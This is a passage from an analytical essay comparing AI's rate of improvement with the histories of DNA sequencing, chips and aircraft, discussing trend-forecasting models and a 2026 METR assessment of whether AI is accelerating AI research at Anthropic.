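The last row is an estimate. The cost of a genome fell 21-fold in the first year after October 2007, and the estimate spreads the rest of the four-year fall evenly over the other three years.

Over periods of equal length, AI's time horizon has grown at nearly the same rate as genomes per dollar did after the new sequencing machines arrived. Most of the gap between AI and sequencing in the long-run figures therefore comes from comparing a short record with a long one. AI still looks faster on price. Roodman and Bye's rate for the cost of AI answers is 2.6 over about three years, compared with about 1.9 for sequencing over three years.

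Chips and aircraft improved much more slowly than AI even at their fastest, so sequencing is the only one of these technologies that makes AI's pace look ordinary. But by 2007 laboratories had been reading DNA for about thirty years, and only the machines were new. Aircraft also improved faster after their first few years. The speed record grew at a rate of about 0.08 from 1903 to 1909 and 0.24 over the next four years.

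### Evidence that rates stay constant

The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, expresses the common view that each technology follows an S-curve and "just the first part" looks exponential. On the simplest S-curve, the improvement rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the technology has reached. A technology at 10% of its ceiling improves at 90% of its initial rate, and one at 80% improves at 20% of that rate.

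Singh and colleagues reply that S-curves describe components, product generations or single companies, while a whole technology domain follows an exponential trend. They cite the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who found that progress in individual components levelled off at some firms but not at others. Rebecca Henderson similarly found that progress in optical photolithography, which uses light to print circuits on chips, seemed to flatten only for a short time.

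To test how consistent trends are, Farmer and Lafond used five years of cost changes for each of 53 technologies to forecast costs up to twenty years ahead, then compared the forecasts with what happened. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The model predicted the size of the forecast errors well. They found some clear breaks in trend, but not enough to make forecasting useless. If improvement in most technologies slowed sharply with age, forecasts from their early years would regularly have overestimated how much costs would fall.

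This evidence is good for established technologies but weaker for new ones. Many of Farmer and Lafond's records are only 15 or 20 years long, and they start when somebody began collecting prices, which may be long after the invention. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972. The MIT group preferred data from after 1976, so it also left out the early years of aircraft, electric motors and many other technologies.

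Lienhard used much longer records and reached a similar conclusion. The accuracy of mechanical clocks roughly doubled every thirty years for five centuries, and the speed of land transport rose almost as steadily from 1803 to 1965. Across 14 examples, Lienhard found that a technology's rate, once established, did not change. What mattered was when the technology began. Those that started before the 1830s all improved slowly, while later ones started faster and faster. Converted to k, Lienhard's fitted line for a technology that began in year b after 1832 is

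k = exp((b − 1832) / 35.8) / 40

On this account, AI would be fast because it is recent, and it would not slow down as it aged.

The rule has since predicted poorly. For a technology that began in 1956, it predicts a rate of 0.80, but the price of solar panels fell at a rate of only about 0.14 between 1956 and 2013. The first commercial nuclear power station also opened in 1956, and nuclear electricity in the United States has become two or three times as expensive since then, according to Farmer and Lafond. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) calls such rising costs "negative learning".

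Lienhard's definitions also make constant rates easier to find. Steam engines fell behind their trend after about 1850, but Lienhard counted them as "completed" from then on and excluded the slowdown. When a new kind of device replaced an old one, Lienhard started a new record. The figures for incandescent lamps, taken from an earlier paper, imply that efficiency rose about 140-fold between 1880 and 1960. In Nordhaus's figures, filament bulbs improved less than sixfold in over a century, so the earlier paper's curve probably includes other kinds of lamp. A curve that combines several kinds of device can rise steadily even if each kind improves more slowly as it matures.

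### How old AI is

The early-phase argument assumes that AI is young, but people date its start from very different events. Researchers adopted the name "artificial intelligence" for a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In 2012, AlexNet made deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, the leading approach to image recognition. The transformer followed in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022.

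The next table shows what each date implies under the two simplest theories: Wright's law with constant output, in which the rate of improvement depends on the technology's age, and Lienhard's rule, in which it depends on the starting date.

| Starting date | Age in 2026 | k from age alone | k from Lienhard's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 0.005 | 0.80 |
| 2012 | 14 | 0.02 | 3.8 |
| 2017 | 9 | 0.04 | 4.4 |
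| 2022 | 4 | 0.08 | 5.0 |

Under the first theory, AI's youth can't explain how fast it has improved, whichever start date is used. Under the second theory, AI has improved faster than expected if it began in 1956, but slower than expected if it began in 2012 or later.

The longest record of AI itself is of the computing used to train it. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates training compute for 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952.

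| Systems | Period | Number in the fit | Doubling time (range) | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21 months (17–29) | 0.39 |
| Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) | 1.46 |
| Large-scale | Late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7–17) | 0.84 |

If AI began in the 1950s, it reversed the early-phase pattern by improving slowly at first and faster later. For almost six decades, its training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, which suggests that researchers mostly used better computers as they became available. Growth then became nearly four times as fast, whereas aircraft had almost stopped getting faster by that age.

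From the small systems of 1952 to the largest models of 2022, training compute grew at an average rate of about 0.64, much lower than the recent rate. Nordhaus found the same rate for computations per dollar after 1980, though the growth in training compute also reflects larger budgets. A comparison of AI with other technologies over their whole lives would have to use this figure.

The choice of start date for the deep learning era barely changes the doubling time, which is 5.6 months counting from 2010 and 5.7 months from 2012. The third row is less certain. Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale systems partly by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. There are only 16 of these systems, so their slower growth might be noise, and the record-setting models grew equally fast before and after September 2015.

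The MIT group defines a technology domain as one function and one body of knowledge, which favours a start date around 2012. Many early AI programs followed hand-written rules, which is a different body of knowledge from training neural networks on large amounts of data. ChatGPT was a new product based on existing methods. The 2012 date is still open to dispute, because researchers were already training neural networks in the 1950s, and models from before AlexNet shared some of its main features.

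If AI dates from 2012, the chip industry's first 14 years are the closest comparison in age. Components per chip doubled every year in that period, and AI training compute has grown about twice as fast. Both measures include growth in size as well as better technology, since early chips also became larger.

### Young technologies that left no record

Chips and aircraft are poor evidence about young technologies in general because they are known successes. A device that improves slowly and finds few buyers disappears, and nobody compiles its prices.

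Farmer and Lafond's data show some of this selection. They started with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available, and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity. Even the original 66 had lasted long enough for someone to record their prices for several years. The costs of the remaining 53 often fell slowly. Black-and-white televisions, for example, became cheaper at a rate of only 0.07 over 22 years, though their quality also improved.

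An invented example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose that out of 100 new technologies, ten improve at a rate of 0.7 and survive, while 90 improve at 0.05 and vanish. The average rate is 0.115, but a historian who studied only the survivors would estimate it at 0.7, about six times the true figure.

AI datasets have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) counts a system as a milestone if it had major historical influence, significantly improved on the best earlier results or had over 1,000 citations, so approaches that failed are mostly missing.

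The bias matters much less for whether AI's speed is unprecedented than for whether it is usual. A single earlier technology that improved as quickly would be a precedent, even if hundreds of others failed. The early records of successful technologies are the right place to look for one, and such speed is rare even there.

### How often progress jumps

A new method can also produce a sudden jump in performance. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new device that reaches 800 units has delivered 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years early.

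The researchers examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its previous pace. These included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump.

These numbers are closer to an upper limit than to a typical frequency, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Discover reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.3 for trends in how well a product did its main job.

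Some jumps are less sudden than they look. Aeroplanes had been improving for 16 years before one crossed the Atlantic non-stop in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Their earlier progress had not affected the record for the fastest crossing because they lacked the range. Similarly, ChatGPT's release may have seemed abrupt because most people had not used earlier language models, which had been improving for years.

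Grace also found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, after the discovery of a new family of superconductors in the 1980s, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace describes the link between jumps and changes in the rate of progress as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a sign that faster progress may follow.

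The study's two AI records had no jumps of ten or more years' progress. The rating of the best chess program rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a trend that covered just two years. Training compute did not jump around 2010 either, although its growth rate changed sharply. The large-scale models that began with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015 used about a hundred times as much compute as other models of their time, but compute was growing so fast that this put them only about three years ahead.

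## Whether fast rates of improvement last

AI's fast improvement matters more if it is likely to continue. Farmer and Lafond's tests suggest that rates of improvement usually persist, and their model estimates the likely error in a forecast made by extending a trend.

### How far a trend can be extended

The model of Farmer and Lafond, in which yearly shocks to the logarithm of cost accumulate, is a random walk with drift:

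ln cost(t) = ln cost(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock whose standard deviation is K.

For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past year-to-year changes, the standard error in the logarithm of cost is

K · √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from new shocks each year. The second comes from errors in estimating the drift. Even a small error grows with each year of the forecast, and errors are more likely when the record is short.

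METR's time horizon data cover about seven years, from 2019 to 2026. The typical error of a forecast four years ahead is therefore about 2.5 times one year's noise, which is the square root of τ + τ²/m with τ = 4 and m = 7. With only two years of data, it would be about 3.5 times.

Nobody has a good estimate of K for AI, but its values for other technologies give a range. The table uses values from Lafond and colleagues and, for sequencing, from Farmer and Lafond. An error factor of 2 means the outcome could easily be twice or half the forecast.

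| If AI were as variable as | K | Error factor after four years, from seven years of data | From two years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Transistors | 0.24 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Computer memory chips | 0.38 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.83 | 8 | 18 |

These figures are a little too low, because shocks in one year tend to carry over partly into the next. The formula was also designed for costs, so applying it to the time horizon assumes that task lengths vary in a similar way.

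The horizon would grow about 117-fold in four years at METR's original rate of 1.19, and about 9,900-fold at the recent rate of 2.3. The second forecast is 85 times the first, a larger gap than any error factor in the table. The formula assumes that the drift never changes, so forecasters cannot use it to choose between the two rates.

Extending a trend has still predicted better than some experts have. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were only about a third of the actual cost. They also warn that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less, because computers improved at an increasing rate over longer periods.

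### Moore's law against Wright's law

A forecaster could instead use Wright's law, which predicts costs from cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues compared the two methods with the kind of test Farmer and Lafond had used, forecasting later costs from five year-to-year changes.

Wright's law did only slightly better, even though its forecasts used the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have. When one law predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. Wright's law seemed to have a small advantage in the longest forecasts, but there were few of those.

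For AI, Wright's law and a simple time trend give different forecasts only if growth in production changes. Growth in the world's AI computing capacity is likely to slow from 3.3-fold a year towards 2.5-fold. If computing capacity is used as a proxy for experience, Wright's law predicts that AI's improvement rate will eventually fall by 23%, for example from 2.3 to about 1.8, while the time trend predicts no change. Neither law accounts for a technology that speeds up its own development.

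### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. Over eleven weeks at the company, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

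Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. It removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, but outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

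METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes some unreleased models.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier pace |
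|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

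METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their own forecasting model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, even with its most aggressive settings.

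### Other explanations for the speed-up

Part of the rise could be a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it fitted quite well with a jump at the release of Mythos, a larger family of Anthropic models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. On this reading progress did speed up, but by less than the headline figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a story of one jump and no lasting change, but thinks the unreleased models rule it out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

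*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) raises a more serious objection. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not double until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have had the same breakthrough later. Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough to have caused it.

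This explanation fits both the lower figure for all developers and the time horizon. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months, only slightly shorter than the four months in METR's January update. If the rate had doubled, the doubling time would have fallen to two months. METR may have seen redacted evidence that rules the explanation out, but the public evidence does not. The case that AI is speeding up its own development is therefore much stronger for one company than for the industry.

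### Why self-improvement could break the pattern

A constant rate of improvement usually takes a growing amount of work. Chip companies kept up the steady pace of Moore's law by hiring more and more researchers. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

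AI could change this by supplying the extra research itself. Suppose that each doubling of AI's efficiency makes the next doubling twice as hard, and that the number of human researchers and the supply of computing stay fixed. What happens next depends on how much each doubling speeds up research:

- If research becomes 1.5 times as fast, the next doubling takes a third longer than the last, and progress slows down.
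- If research becomes exactly twice as fast, every doubling takes the same time.
- If research becomes 2.5 times as fast, each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. Starting from four months, the doublings take 4, 3.2, 2.6 months and so on.

In the last case, the doubling times add up to no more than 20 months, however many doublings there are. Efficiency cannot become infinite, so something would have to interrupt the process first. Until then, a trend fitted to earlier data would badly underestimate progress. Evidence that AI speeds up research does not settle which case applies, because the difficulty of finding new ideas can grow even faster than the speed of research.

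Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

1. For better methods alone to double the growth rate of effective compute, they must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
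2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work done, so work must rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4- to 9-fold.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the required increase might be about tenfold.

Cotra's tenfold figure means that each researcher does ten days of work in a day, a much larger gain than having ten times as many colleagues. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times with internal models, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. But people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and Cotra's calculation starts from METR's uncertain estimate. If AI has only raised the pace 1.3-fold, the same kind of calculation gives a much smaller figure.

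Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, if the newer code is of similar quality and no more verbose, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion.

AI R&D is still some way from full automation. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

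### Computing as a precedent

Engineers have used computers to design new computers for decades. They use them to lay out circuits and test designs before manufacturing, and no team could arrange billions of transistors by hand. If technologies that improve their own tools always accelerated, computing should have improved at a faster and faster rate over those decades.

The cost of computing fell faster after 1980 than before, which fits the idea of feedback. But it has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s, even though design software was better than ever. Growth in transistors per chip also did not speed up. These trends also reflect new materials, larger factories and more engineers, so they cannot show how much the software contributed.

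Computing is at best a partial precedent for AI, because design software did only some of the work of developing chips. People still chose what to build, and each new generation of chips needed a factory that took years to plan and equip. An AI system that could also choose and run experiments would take over much more of the process. A new training method can be copied as soon as it works, but testing it still requires chips. In Cotra's simple model, doing ten times as much research work without more computing for experiments makes the search for better methods only about three times as fast.

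### Reasons to expect a slowdown

First, the loop may be too weak. Naam calculates that it would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself (see the section on earlier technologies). In the example above, each doubling of AI's efficiency would then make research only 7 to 15% faster, but research would have to become twice as fast for the loop to sustain itself. The next doubling would therefore take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as the last. Naam argues that better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

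Naam published this argument in September 2026, before METR's assessment, and said that better data were needed. The assessment weakens the claim that AI has had little effect on the speed of research. Mowshowitz also reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. But a doubled pace does not show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic was still adding computing during the period. Naam's argument concerns what would happen if AI alone had to make up for new ideas getting harder to find.

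Chips, power and money could also run short. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, examined these limits and found no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. If trends continued, the largest models then would use 1,000 times the training compute of the largest in 2025. The machines to train one would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of American output, and would need gigawatts of power.

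Epoch's figures also suggest when the supply of computing would limit training runs. A single leading run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity. Training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, and Epoch expected total capacity to grow 2.3-fold. At those rates, a run's share would roughly double each year and reach 100% in five to six years. In practice the limit would come sooner, since no developer can use every chip in the world, but capacity has since grown faster than Epoch expected. Investors may lose interest before supply runs short, as funders did with particle accelerators and power turbines.

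The recent rate may also depend on a one-time increase in reinforcement learning's share of spending on computing. *METR Time Horizons*, an article about the January 2026 update, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share is sizeable. When the share was only 5%, a developer could increase spending on this training tenfold by raising the share to 50%. After that, the spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The argument is sound for reinforcement learning, but METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, and developers may find another method to expand.

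Finally, the time horizon could be following an S-curve that has not yet visibly flattened. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and can never exceed 4,000. Its growth rate would now be 99% of the initial rate, falling to 91% in a year and to half in two years. An S-curve with such a high ceiling would fit the existing data almost as well as an exponential, so it is hard to rule out a slowdown or to predict when one would occur.

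Developers could also slow down deliberately, and Lifland and colleagues' forecasts assume that they won't do so to any great extent.

### What would separate the forecasts

The competing forecasts give very different time horizons by November 2028. The table starts from 40 hours in November 2026. Its last row assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| What happens | Time horizon in November 2028 |
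|---|---|
| The original trend returns, with a doubling every seven months | 430 hours, or about 11 working weeks |
| An S-curve with a ceiling of 4,000 hours | 2,000 hours, or one working year |
| The recent trend continues, with a doubling every 3.6 months | 4,100 hours, or two working years |
| Growth keeps accelerating | 55,000 hours, or 27 working years |

If AI progress is as variable as progress in memory chips, a two-year forecast has an error factor of about 1.9, and the first row should be easy to tell from the third. If it is as variable as progress in DNA sequencing, the factor is 3.8, and even the gap between those two rows might be due to chance. After two years, the S-curve and the recent trend would differ only twofold in level, but growth on the S-curve would be half as fast.

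METR may not be able to measure horizons this long, since it cannot easily pay people to spend a year or more on each task. Tracking how fast each company's models improve on a common index is more practical. If nostalgebraist is right, the scores of Anthropic's models should keep rising at their new rate through 2027 and 2028. If AI is speeding up AI research, that rate should keep increasing, and other companies' rates should increase too as they automate their research.

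Lifland and colleagues' prediction is easier to check. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather depend on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. Their simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecast will have failed if, at the end of 2028, leading companies still rely on people to choose research directions and have not deliberately slowed down.

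As long as developers keep adding computing power, none of these observations would show whether the loop can sustain itself. To test that, a company could publish how quickly its methods improve when the computing power for both training and experiments stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last if Naam is right, and less time if better AI more than makes up for new ideas getting harder to find.
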